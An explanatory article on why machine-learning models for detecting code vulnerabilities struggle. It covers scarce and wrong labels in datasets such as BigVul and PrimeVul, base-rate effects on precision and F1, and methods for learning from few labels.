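# Why code vulnerability detection models struggle with scarce labels, wrong labels and unfamiliar projects

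## What vulnerability detection models learn from and how they are scored

Vulnerability detection is the search for flaws in software that an attacker can use to break its security. Security specialists have long done this by reading code and by using static analysers, which examine a program without executing it, and fuzzers, which execute it on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Over the past decade, researchers have also tried machine learning. They train a model on pieces of source code labelled vulnerable or not vulnerable, then apply it to unlabelled code.

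Progress in vulnerability detection has been hard to measure. *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 87 highly cited papers on vulnerability detection models and found no clear upward trend in reported scores on the three most popular datasets, although many of the papers claimed an advance. Models that score well on a research dataset also tend to do badly on projects absent from their training data. Both problems are closely related to where the training examples come from and how the scores are calculated.

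### How a flaw becomes a labelled example

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is the US government's public catalogue of known flaws. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (data change without permission) or availability (a service stops working).

A publicly reported vulnerability can receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. The CVE Program's *Terminology* explains that the identifier lets people know they are discussing the same flaw. For example, Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, is CVE-2014-0160. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a category of weakness, and a single CWE can cover thousands of CVEs. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains the list of more than 900 CWEs. NVD's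 *CWE Slice* describes the list as a hierarchy, with broad types at the top and narrower ones beneath.

Here is a C function with a flaw, shortened from an example in MITRE's *CWE-125*, the entry for out-of-bounds reads:

```c
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    if (index < len) {
        return array[index];
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The caller passes an array, its length and a position. The check rules out positions past the end of the array but not negative ones. With an index of −3 the program returns whatever sits in memory three places before the array starts, which might be part of a cryptographic key, or an address that helps with a further attack. (Whether an attacker can get a negative index this far depends on the code that calls the function, and none of that code is in view.) The repair changes one line:

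```diff
-    if (index < len) {
+    if (index >= 0 && index < len) {
```

Developers store such a change in the project's history as a commit, and a commit that repairs a vulnerability is called a fixing commit. Most datasets get their labels from fixing commits. *DIVERSEVUL* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual rule, which labels the version of a changed function before the fixing commit as vulnerable and the version after it as non-vulnerable. Unchanged functions in the same files are also labeled non-vulnerable. The rule is easy to apply, but when a fixing commit also changes functions that had no flaw, their earlier versions are wrongly labeled vulnerable.

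### The function-level task

A standard detection model takes the text of one function and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds a chosen threshold, the model classifies the function as vulnerable. Of the 87 papers that Ristea and colleagues surveyed, 86% used this kind of yes-or-no classification and 63% applied it to single functions, nearly always in C or C++. A yes-or-no result doesn't identify the type of weakness or the line a developer needs to look at.

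Write x for a function, y for its label (1 for vulnerable, 0 for not) and g(x) for the model's output. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the n labelled examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) Σ L(g(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss L is usually cross-entropy, which is −log g(x) for a vulnerable function and −log(1 − g(x)) for a non-vulnerable one, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. Researchers keep part of the data out of training and test the model on it.

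Expecting a good test score to carry over to later use assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the code the model will later be run on are all independent draws from one distribution, with the same mix of projects, coding habits and kinds of flaw, and the same share of vulnerable functions. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) split each dataset at random into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, which they describe as standard practice. A random split almost guarantees that the training and test sets resemble each other, but it doesn't make either set more like the code in a new project.

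### Token models and graph models

Token models treat a function as a sequence of words. They usually split the text with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and merges the pairs that most often occur together (*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, 2025). A common word such as `return` becomes one token, while a rare variable name is split into several. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then computes a vector for each token, using a mechanism called attention to weigh how much the other tokens matter to it. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) built their detector, *LineVul*, on CodeBERT, a transformer that had already learned to fill in hidden tokens in 2.3 million functions, none of them in C or C++. They fine-tuned CodeBERT by continuing its training on labelled functions,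 and used its attention scores to rank the lines of a flagged function by how suspicious they were. Researchers fine-tune CodeT5, a general code model, in the same way. In its first round of training, CodeT5 also learned to mark which tokens are names of variables or functions, and to restore those names when they were masked.

Input length is a practical limit for these models. LineVul takes in at most 512 tokens, and *StagedVulBERT* (2024) reports that only 61% of vulnerable programs fit within that limit. For the rest, the flaw may be in the part that gets cut off. According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), CodeT5 was also trained on inputs of at most 512 tokens.

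Graph models take the structure of the program as input. An abstract syntax tree records how the code nests, for instance that `return array[index]` is inside the `if`. A control-flow graph records the order in which statements can run. A data-flow graph records how values move through the code, here from the parameter `index` to both the comparison and the array access. A code property graph combines the syntax tree, the control flow and the dependencies between statements. ReVeal builds a code property graph for each function and gives every node a vector based on its code and type. Its gated graph network then repeatedly updates each node with information from its neighbours, adds up the node vectors and classifies the sum. Devign also uses a gated graph network. DeepDFA imitates a classic compiler analysis that works out which variable assignments can reach which statements. It gives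 each node of the control-flow graph a coded description of the assignments made there, and the network passes these descriptions along the edges. For a function like `get_value`, the graph already contains the link between the check and the array access, whereas a token model has to learn that link from examples.

### The datasets

Devign and ReVeal are also the names of datasets released with the models. The table lists the seven datasets that appear most often in work on data quality. The counts for Juliet, Devign, BigVul and D2A come from Croft and colleagues, and those for ReVeal and DiverseVul come from Chen and colleagues. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul.

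| Dataset | Source of the labels | Functions | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Synthetic programs generated from known flawed patterns | 253,002 | 36.8% |
| Devign | Commits selected by keyword, then reviewed by hand | 27,318 | 45.6% |
| BigVul | Fixing commits linked from CVE records | 188,636 | 5.8% |
| D2A | Static-analyser warnings that disappear after a bug fix | 1,295,623 | 1.4% |
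| ReVeal | Security patches in Chromium and Debian | 18,169 | 9.2% |
| DiverseVul | Fixing commits found through two security issue trackers | 349,437 | 5.4% |
| PrimeVul | Fixing commits from four earlier datasets, under stricter rules | 235,768 | 3.0% |

The reported dataset sizes are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues count 264,919 functions in BigVul, while Croft and colleagues count 188,636. For DiverseVul, Chen and colleagues give 330,492 as the number of non-vulnerable functions in one place and as the total in another. The table follows the first reading. On the second, the vulnerable share would be 5.7%.

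BigVul, Devign and ReVeal are the most widely used of these collections. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, cite a count by Risse and colleagues in which 53 of 81 detection papers used at least one of the three. Ding and colleagues later built PrimeVul to get cleaner labels. They label a function vulnerable only if it is the only one the fixing commit changed, or if the NVD's description of the flaw names either the function or a file in which the commit changed no other function.

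The vulnerable share in the last column ranges from 1.4% to 45.6% because people assembled the datasets differently. Devign is nearly balanced because it takes only changed functions, from both security commits and other commits, and leaves out the large amount of code that nobody was editing. Real-Vul, a 2024 dataset that draws on whole repositories, is 0.3% vulnerable in the comparison by Ristea and colleagues. The share of examples that are truly vulnerable is called the base rate, and several of the usual scores depend heavily on it.

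### What the scores measure

Every test of a yes-or-no detector produces four counts. True positives (TP) are vulnerable functions that the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are vulnerable functions that it misses. False positives (FP) are non-vulnerable functions that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are non-vulnerable functions that it does not flag.

Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-vulnerable functions that it flags. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable. Precision probably matters most to the developer who has to review the flagged functions.

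Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is close to useless when vulnerabilities are rare. PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 others, so a program that never flags anything is 97.32% accurate. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, and the best was slightly less accurate than that on this test set, at 97.27%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

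F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays low if either precision or recall is low. Of the 87 surveyed papers, 68 report it, and Fu and Tantithamthavorn find that LineVul's F1 is 160% to 379% higher than that of earlier methods. Ding and colleagues object that F1 gives missed vulnerabilities and false alarms equal weight, even though people will soon stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They propose capping the false positive rate at 0.5% and reporting the share of vulnerabilities that the model then misses. CodeBERT has a respectable F1 of 63% on BigVul, but under that cap it misses 82% of the vulnerable functions.

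The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions that have no correlation with the labels.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls and both rise from 0 to 1. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen non-vulnerable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Neither recall nor the false positive rate depends on the base rate, the share of functions that are vulnerable. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC even when nearly all its alarms are false, which is why Ristea and colleagues warn against relying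 on it.

### Why the base rate decides what an alarm is worth

Suppose a project has N functions, of which a share p is vulnerable, and a detector has recall r and false positive rate f. There are pN vulnerable functions, and the detector flags rpN of them. There are (1 − p)N others, and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the first number of alarms divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

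precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Chen and colleagues give realistic values for r and f. They trained 11 kinds of model on six merged datasets and tested them on a random tenth of the 523,956 functions, 7.9% of which are labeled vulnerable. ReVeal, the only graph model, reached an F1 of 30%, compared with 32% to 47% for the ten transformers, though it is far smaller than any of them. It performed comparably to the transformers on CVEfixes alone, a smaller collection of fixes linked to CVE records, so the ranking depends on the amount of data. The best model was NatGen, a version of CodeT5 trained further to turn artificially clumsy code back into the kind developers write. It had a recall of 43.25% and a false positive rate of 3.47%.

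Take 10,000 functions at a base rate of 8%. Of the 800 vulnerable ones NatGen flags 346, and of the other 9,200 it flags 319, so precision is 346 / 665, or 52%. That agrees with the 51.81% that Chen and colleagues measured. Now let the base rate be 1%. The model catches 43 of 100 vulnerable functions and raises 344 false alarms over the other 9,900, and precision drops to 11%. The model has not changed at all between the two cases. The same arithmetic gives the other scores:

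| Score | Base rate 8% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 43% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 96% |
| Precision | 52% | 11% |
| F1 | 47% | 18% |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.21 |

As the share of vulnerable functions falls, accuracy rises even though most alarms are false. F1 and MCC do reflect the lower base rate, so an F1 score from Devign, where almost half the functions are vulnerable, can't be compared with one from PrimeVul. At a base rate of 1%, NatGen would need a false positive rate of about 0.44%, roughly an eighth of its actual rate, for half its alarms to be real.

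Even the 11% is probably too high, because it depends on recall and the false positive rate staying the same when the model moves to new code, and on the labels used to measure both being correct.

*When Labels Are Scarce* (Khalal, Fettal and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for learning from few labels, lists five constraints on these detectors. Labels are scarce and noisy. Models trained on one project transfer poorly to others. Many flaws depend on control flow and data flow across long stretches of a program. Extracting graphs and fine-tuning whole models takes a lot of computation. Finally, duplicated code in random splits and severe class imbalance distort evaluations.

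## Why reliable labels are scarce, and how far methods for few labels help

Millions of open-source functions are available to download, but hardly any have reliable labels. Datasets contain few vulnerable functions, few examples of most weakness types, and few projects with more than a handful of known flaws. A method that helps with one of these shortages may not help with the other two.

### Few flaws, few weakness types, few projects

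In 2026, Zhang and Chen released a dataset that merges BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. Before the merge, language-model agents checked the vulnerable labels by running the code. Zhang and Chen also removed exact copies. The dataset contains 537,591 functions, of which 15,890 (2.96%) are vulnerable.

Of the vulnerable functions, 14,181 have at least one CWE, and these span 145 categories. The three most common are CWE-119 (operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer) and two narrower categories it includes, CWE-125 (out-of-bounds reads) and CWE-787 (out-of-bounds writes). Together they cover a third of the vulnerable functions. The top ten categories account for about two-thirds of all CWE assignments, which leaves 5,691 for the other 135, or about 42 each. After the usual 80/10/10 split, each of those 135 has on average 34 examples for training and four for testing. Most of the 900-odd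 categories on MITRE's list have no examples.

Linux and Chrome supply 36.79% of the functions in the dataset. The true share is a little higher, because the source data list the 2.6 series of the Linux kernel as a separate project with another 10,197 functions. The ten largest projects make up half of the dataset, and more than 900 others make up the rest, with an average of about 293 functions each. If the proportion of vulnerable functions in these smaller projects matches that of the whole dataset, they have fewer than nine vulnerable functions each on average.

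Rare weakness types are not always the hardest to detect. Chen and colleagues broke down CodeT5 Base's results by weakness type (CWE). The model found 34% of the out-of-bounds writes, the most common type in its training data. It found only 18% of the use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, although these made up more than 5% of the training data. It found 50% of the cross-site scripting flaws, which made up under 0.5% of the training data. But the test set had just 12 functions with that flaw, of which the model found six, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The shortage of examples therefore limits testing as well as training, and for most kinds of flaw these data are too few to show whether a detector works.

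Public records may become less helpful as a source of labels. Zhang and Chen note that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, announced it would add details such as the weakness type to the riskiest entries first. A growing share of new CVEs may therefore have no weakness type listed.

### Why a non-vulnerable label proves so little

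One bad input is enough to show that a function is vulnerable, but showing that it isn't requires ruling out every input, from every caller, in every state the program can reach. Even the small function `get_value` takes two integers besides its array. If each has 32 bits, there are about 18 billion billion combinations, and testing a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A formal proof can rule out a particular kind of error in a particular program, but it covers only the errors somebody thought to specify, and the datasets don't come with such proofs.

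Running the program may not show whether it is vulnerable either. Zhang and Chen note that an attack can fail because it tried too few inputs, never reached the relevant code, or relied on a check that couldn't detect the damage. They therefore don't label code non-vulnerable solely because an attack failed.

In most datasets, "non-vulnerable" means only that nobody has reported a flaw in that function. Some of these functions contain latent vulnerabilities, which are flaws that nobody knew about when researchers built the dataset. Positive-unlabelled learning therefore treats code without a vulnerable label as unknown.

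Many flaws that developers know about also go unrecorded. Developers sometimes fix a vulnerability without saying so in the commit message or requesting a CVE, which is known as a silent fix. *MADE-WIC* (Mock, Melegati and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of vulnerabilities that lack any annotation at more than 60% and names silent fixes as one reason. It cites a 2022 paper on HERMES, a tool for finding vulnerability-fixing commits. The figure must be rough, because nobody can count unrecorded flaws. When a fix is silent, the dataset loses a vulnerable example, and if another commit brings the same file into the collection, the flawed function may be included as non-vulnerable.

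### What a label costs

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two security researchers independently reviewed 300 functions that existing datasets label vulnerable. They read each fixing commit, and the CVE report where there was one, and had 15 minutes per function to decide whether it was the source of a vulnerability. Even with a fixing commit pointing to the suspected flaw, the work took more than 150 hours, or at least half an hour per function. The two initially agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion, so a single reviewer would have produced a noticeably different set of labels.

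Earlier manual labeling also took a lot of work. Chen and colleagues report that three researchers spent about 600 hours in total on Devign, and they reviewed commits rather than individual functions. SVEN, which He and Vechev published in 2023, has 1,606 manually checked functions, half of them vulnerable. Ding and colleagues examined a sample of the vulnerable functions and judged 94% of the labels correct, the highest share for any earlier dataset they checked. But SVEN covers only nine CWEs, and only 417 of its vulnerable functions are in C or C++. Ding and colleagues consider it too small and too narrow for training deep networks.

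Agents have made checking much cheaper. Zhang and Chen estimate that their audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost $60,000 in total, or $1.67 for each of the 35,849 functions. At the pace of Risse's reviewers, the same job would take a person about 18,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

The low price is for a fairly easy version of the problem, though. The agents started from a fixing commit and checked whether a suspected flaw was real, and they did this only for functions labelled vulnerable. At the same rate, checking the 521,701 functions labelled non-vulnerable in the final dataset would cost about $870,000. The cost per function might also be higher, since there would be no fix to show the agents where to look. These checks would probably find some latent vulnerabilities, but they couldn't certify the remaining functions as safe.

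### What more data buys

Chen and colleagues tested whether more labelled data helps. They trained each of their 11 models three times: on CVEfixes alone, on five earlier datasets merged (CVEfixes, Devign, ReVeal, BigVul and CrossVul), and on those five plus their own DiverseVul. The test set was the same each time and drew on all six datasets. The table gives the F1 scores of six models, in percent. The counts of vulnerable functions are from before the split into training and test data.

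| Model | CVEfixes alone | Five datasets | Five plus DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 8,932 | 30,532 | 41,377 |
| ReVeal | 12.8 | 25.5 | 29.8 |
| RoBERTa | 8.5 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| T5 Base | 9.6 | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| CodeT5 Small | 16.3 | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| CodeT5 Base | 14.8 | 46.2 | 45.7 |
| NatGen | 11.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |

The amount of training data may not explain all of the large jump from the first column to the second. A model trained only on CVEfixes has to classify test functions from collections that cover other projects and use other labelling rules. Devign, for example, contributes up to 11,888 vulnerable functions to the merged data, all from two projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. Adding Devign to the training data gives the model more examples and also makes the training data more similar to the test set.

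A second experiment separates the two effects. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5 Small on random samples of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the merged training data, and repeated this with ten random splits. F1 rose as the samples grew. Since every sample came from the same mixture as the test set, this is good evidence that more data of the same kind helps.

Adding data from another collection helped much less. DiverseVul added 10,845 new vulnerable functions to the five earlier datasets, an increase of more than a third, and 295 new projects. Seven of the 11 models improved, by 2.4 points on average, and four got worse. CodeT5 Small and CodeT5 Base each lost about half a point, and NatGen gained 0.2. Each setting had only one training run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

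It's odd that the best models gained nothing, because about a quarter of the vulnerable functions in the merged collection come only from DiverseVul, and training on more of DiverseVul should have helped with those. Chen and colleagues suggest that collecting more datasets may no longer help. Wrong labels could also explain the result, since many wrong labels in the test set would limit the measured score however much the model had learned.

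For a company scanning its own code, a few hundred labels from that code may be more useful than thousands from elsewhere, but they are also the labels it is least likely to have.

### Reweighting the examples there are

An easier response to the imbalance is to use class weights, which make each vulnerable example count for more. The loss on a vulnerable function becomes −w log g(x) for some w greater than 1, while the loss on other functions is unchanged. Chen and colleagues set w in proportion to the number of non-vulnerable functions per vulnerable one, which is about 12 in their merged data. CodeT5 Small's recall rose from 42% to 61% and its F1 from 45.1% to 48.3%, but its false positive rate doubled from 3.9% to 8.0%.

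Whether that is an improvement depends on how common vulnerable functions are. If 1% of functions are vulnerable, the same recall and false positive rates give a precision of 9.9% without the weights and 7.2% with them. With the weights, the model finds more flaws, but reviewers must check more false alarms for each one.

Ding and colleagues tried class weights from 5 to 40 on PrimeVul, where non-vulnerable functions outnumber vulnerable ones by about 32 to 1. F1 rose slightly, but with the false positive rate capped at 0.5%, the model still missed around 90% of the vulnerable functions at every weight. Class weights seem mostly to make a model more likely to flag functions as vulnerable, and to do little to help it tell the two classes apart.

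Chen and colleagues also tried giving each project equal weight in training. Their sampler picks a project, each with equal probability, and then a function from that project, so Linux no longer dominates. On the random split, CodeT5 Small's F1 fell from 45.1% to 35.3%, and CodeBERT's from 37.9% to 24.5%. Balancing adds no new examples from small projects, so F1 probably fell because the models trained repeatedly on the same few functions from those projects and trained less on the large projects that make up most of the test set.

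### Pretraining on unlabelled code

Self-supervised pretraining trains a model on tasks whose answers come from the code itself, so nobody has to label anything. CodeT5, for example, learns to restore masked variable names. PDBERT, one of the models that Khalal and colleagues survey, learns to predict which statements depend on which others, using answers from a static analyser. Training on a much smaller labelled set then turns the pretrained model into a vulnerability detector. The method assumes that what a model learns from ordinary code is what it needs to recognize flaws.

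T5 Base and CodeT5 Base have the same architecture and 220 million parameters each, but T5 learned from English web text and CodeT5 from code, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of pretraining data. Their F1 scores are 9.6% and 14.8% when trained on CVEfixes alone, and 39.4% and 46.2% on the five datasets. T5 Base reaches only 42.3% with all six datasets, so here pretraining on code helped more than 10,845 extra vulnerable functions. Pretraining on code can therefore save labels, but with the fewest labels, where help matters most, CodeT5 Base still reached only 14.8%.

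The choice of pretraining task seems to matter more than whether the pretraining data includes code. PolyCoder learned to predict the next token in a large body of code that included C and C++. With all the training data, it reached an F1 of 32.0%, slightly below the 33.0% of GPT-2 Base, a similar model pretrained on web pages.

### Pseudo-labelling

Some methods have a model produce some of its own training labels. Researchers train the model on a small labelled set, run it on unlabelled code, and retrain it with its most confident predictions added as labels. The systems in Khalal and colleagues' survey differ mainly in how they choose which labels to keep. Shar and colleagues use a committee of decision trees and accept a label only when the trees agree with high confidence. Meng and colleagues connect similar functions in a graph and spread labels from a few known cases. In the system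 of Yu and colleagues, one model labels code for another, a filter removes uncertain labels, and the training loss tolerates some wrong ones.

All of this assumes that confident predictions are mostly right. That's doubtful when vulnerable functions are rare, as a rough calculation from measured error rates shows. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on PrimeVul and capped false positives at 0.5% of non-vulnerable functions. CodeBERT did best under that cap, and it found 11.2% of the vulnerable functions. Suppose it labels 10,000 new functions, of which 300 are vulnerable. It correctly marks about 34 of them as vulnerable, and wrongly marks up to 49 of the other 9,700. As many as six in ten of its vulnerable labels are then wrong. It also misses 266 vulnerable functions, which make up 2.7% of those it labels non-vulnerable. That is hardly better than the 3% error rate from labeling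 every function non-vulnerable.

When the next model is trained on such labels, it learns the first model's mistakes, which Khalal and colleagues call confirmation bias. Better filters reduce this problem by discarding more of the unlabelled code, but the code they keep is likely to be the easy cases.

A related method gets labels for single statements out of labels for whole functions. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) starts from the rule that a function is vulnerable if at least one of its statements is:

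Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ)

Y is the function's label and y₁ to yₙ are the unknown labels of its statements. During training, the k statements with the highest scores receive the function's label as a pseudo-label. These pseudo-labels are inaccurate at first, because the model can't yet tell which statements matter, but they improve as training continues. Datasets already contain function labels, whereas labelling each line by hand would add to the half hour it already takes to label a function. If a function is wrongly labelled vulnerable, though, the model learns from k of its harmless statements as if they were vulnerable too.

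### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning works on the vectors that a model computes for functions. It pulls the vectors of matching items together and pushes others apart, in the hope that the resulting arrangement needs fewer labels to divide into vulnerable and non-vulnerable. In a common version, the loss for function i is

−log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ) ]

where zᵢ is the function's vector, zᵢ′ is the vector of a slightly altered version of it, s measures the similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all functions in the current batch. The loss is small when a function is much closer to its own altered version than to anything else.

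This approach assumes that the alteration leaves the function's security unchanged, which can easily be false. The repair of `get_value` adds one condition to one line, so a model that has learned to ignore small edits may well ignore it. Khalal and colleagues also warn that badly chosen alterations can erase the signs of a vulnerability.

Ding and colleagues altered the vectors instead of the code, by randomly switching off parts of the network. They trained UniXcoder, another pretrained code model, on this objective and on classification at the same time. F1 on PrimeVul rose from 21.43% to 21.73%. They attribute the tiny gain to the objective pushing any two functions apart, even when both belong to the same class. With 32 non-vulnerable functions for every vulnerable one, two functions picked at random are both non-vulnerable about 94% of the time, so most of the pushing does not help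 separate vulnerable functions from non-vulnerable ones.

A second version pushed apart only functions with different labels, and F1 reached 24.46%. But the share of vulnerabilities missed under the 0.5% cap rose from 89.2% to 90.5%. Ding and colleagues also tested the models on telling a vulnerable function from its own repaired version. UniXcoder classified both functions correctly in 9 of 564 pairs (1.6%) with ordinary training and 13 (2.3%) with the improved objective. The second version also uses the label of every training function, so the experiment shows what the objective adds when labels are available but provides little evidence about training without them.

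### Few-shot learning

Few-shot learning addresses the shortage of examples per weakness type. The aim is a model that can adapt to a new type from K labelled examples, where K is often between one and five. One approach, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), practises this adaptation during training. For each practice type t, the model takes a small step from its current parameters θ,

θₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

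where Lₜ is the loss on the K examples, ∇Lₜ its gradient and α the size of the step. Training then adjusts θ so that the adapted parameters θₜ do well on other examples of the same type. The result is a starting point from which a few steps go a long way. Few-VulD, a system in Khalal and colleagues' survey, applies this kind of method to fragments of code whose statements depend on one another.

This works only if the new weakness type resembles the practice types and the K examples are typical of it. If five examples of out-of-bounds writes all come from image parsers, the model may learn more about image parsers than about out-of-bounds writes. Khalal and colleagues report that results depend heavily on which examples the model gets. The practice types also need many labels, so the method shifts the labelling work from the new type to older ones.

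A large language model can be given the examples in its prompt, with no training. Ding and colleagues tried this in 2024 with two examples per prompt. GPT-4 gave the right answer for both versions of a function in 5.1% of pairs, and in 12.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Random guessing scored 22.7%. GPT-4 did worse than chance because, in the two-example setting, it called both versions vulnerable 72% of the time. Models have advanced so much since then that these results are mainly of historical interest, but they show that two examples didn't teach GPT-4 to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

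Other results are more encouraging. Khalal and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues found that prompts with well-chosen examples of the relevant CWEs could outperform smaller fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues froze most of a pretrained model and trained only a short prompt, which consistently outperformed full fine-tuning when labelled data was scarce.

### Generated examples

When vulnerable functions are scarce, a language model can generate more. *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) compares generating new vulnerable functions from a few examples with rewriting existing ones so that they look different but behave the same and keep their flaw. Both methods improved the classifiers, and combining them worked best. Rewriting adds no new flaws, so it can't do much for a weakness type with only three examples. Generating new functions can help more in that case, provided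 that they have the intended flaw and resemble code that people write.

The largest gain from any of these methods came from adding generated vulnerable functions to real training code. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) added 100 such functions for each of 25 major CWEs, 2,500 in all, to the TitanVul training set. UniXcoder's F1 on a separate test set, BenchVul, rose from 0.752 to 0.876, and its accuracy from 0.767 to 0.874. Results improved for nearly all the weakness types, and none of the generated functions duplicated anything in BenchVul.

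These scores come from a test set in which vulnerable functions are common. An F1 of 0.876 with an accuracy of 0.874 is possible only if at least 44% of the test functions are vulnerable. If exactly half are, the scores imply that recall rose from 71% to 89% while the false positive rate fell from 17% to 14%. Class weights did not improve both. At the same rates, if only 3% of functions were vulnerable, precision would rise from 11% to 16%. That is a substantial improvement, but more than four out of five alarms would still be false. Generated functions also don't add any real projects to the data.

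### Choosing which functions to label

Active learning is a way to choose the most useful functions to label when people will label only a few. In each round, an expert labels more functions, usually those the model is least certain about. *Smart Cuts* (2025) describes an earlier tool, HARMLESS, which updates its model after each round of inspection to guide security experts to the riskiest parts of the code.

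The usual selection rule picks functions the model is uncertain about, but some of these may be beyond what it can learn, so labelling them wouldn't help. *Smart Cuts* therefore adds dataset maps, which track how confidently and consistently a model classifies each example during training, and removes the examples that are hard to learn. This should waste fewer labels, but it may also remove the types of flaw that detectors are worst at. For example, recall for use-after-free errors is 18% despite plenty of training examples, so these errors could easily look unlearnable.

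### Label budgets without a common unit

Khalal and colleagues call a method label-efficient if it reaches a given level of performance with fewer labelled examples on the same dataset, split and metric. Checking this requires the label budget, which is the number of labelled examples the method may use. Of the 46 studies in their survey, eight give the budget as a number of examples per type, six give it as a percentage of the dataset, and 11 use no labelled training data. In the other 21, the budget is unreported or unclear.

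Even stated label budgets are hard to compare. Five examples for each of 25 weakness types make 125 labels, while 10% of PrimeVul's training set is 18,443 labels, only about 557 of them for vulnerable functions. Both count as learning from few labels, but at half an hour per function, an expert would need about 60 hours to label the first set and more than 9,000 to label the second. Studies that rely on prompting rarely report how many examples they put in the prompt or how often an expert stepped in.

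Methods that need fewer labels can also require more work or computation elsewhere. Khalal and colleagues found that graph-based methods tend to need more code preparation, contrastive and semi-supervised methods more complicated training, and language models more computation per function. Fourteen of the 46 studies mention using a model through a paid interface, but very few calculate what it cost.

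The natural way to test a label-saving method is to train it and an ordinary method on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels and plot a performance curve for each. Khalal and colleagues found that studies report such comparisons less consistently than results for a single number of labels. Chen and colleagues' sampling experiment produces a curve only for ordinary fine-tuning. The 2025 experiment with generated functions compares results with and without 2,500 extra functions, but doesn't vary the amount of real data.

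At Zhang and Chen's rate, agents can check 1,000 suspected vulnerabilities for about $1,700 if each has a fixing commit, so a method that reduces the need for such labels by a thousand now saves very little money. Label-saving methods are more useful where no fixing commits exist, as in a new project or for a weakness type that few people have reported.

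## How functions come to be labelled wrongly

When a commit fixes a vulnerability, the usual labelling rule marks the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable, and the unchanged functions in the same files as non-vulnerable. BigVul, CVEfixes, CrossVul, ReVeal and DiverseVul follow both parts of this rule, while Devign, which has no unchanged functions, follows only the first.

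The rule assumes that the commit really is a security fix, that every function it changes was flawed, and that nothing else in those files was. A commit in Zstandard (zstd), Facebook's compression library, shows how badly this can go. Commit 3e5cdf1 is the listed fix for CVE-2019-11922, and Zhang and Chen worked through it in detail. It changes four functions. One of them, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, could write a byte to the output buffer without checking that any room was left. The repair adds the check, shown here in simplified form:

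```diff
 case set_rle:
+    if (dstCapacity == 0) return ERROR(dstSize_tooSmall);
     *op = codeTable[0];
```

In the other three functions, the "vulnerable" and "repaired" versions differ only in the debugging messages the commit adds. BigVul labels all four functions vulnerable, so three of the labels are wrong. The CVE record also gives the wrong weakness type, CWE-362 (a race condition), when the defect is a missing capacity check.

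### Why harmless functions get a vulnerable label

Sometimes the commit doesn't fix a vulnerability. Even in Devign, whose builders reviewed the commits by hand, Ding and colleagues found some that only moved code or improved compatibility with an operating system. BigVul matches some CVE records to the wrong commits. The Chromium browser, whose main repository is not on GitHub, supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions. Croft and colleagues found that most of the Chromium reports they checked led to the wrong commit.

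A real fix can also require changes to code that isn't vulnerable. Suppose a function overflows a buffer because it isn't given the buffer's size. The developer adds a size parameter, so every function that calls it has to be edited. The rule labels all those callers vulnerable.

Finally, developers often make unrelated changes while fixing something, such as renaming a constant, reformatting a few lines or, as in zstd, adding debugging messages. Chen and colleagues found that 4% of the vulnerable labels they checked in DiverseVul came from changes to whitespace alone. The figure was 6% in a sample from BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul.

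Two teams counted how often each cause was behind the wrong labels they found:

| Dataset and audit | Wrong labels | Commit is not a security fix | Change accommodates the fix | Unrelated edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, Risse and colleagues | 61 | 21% | 48% | 31% |
| BigVul, Croft and colleagues | 32 | 47% | 28% | 25% |
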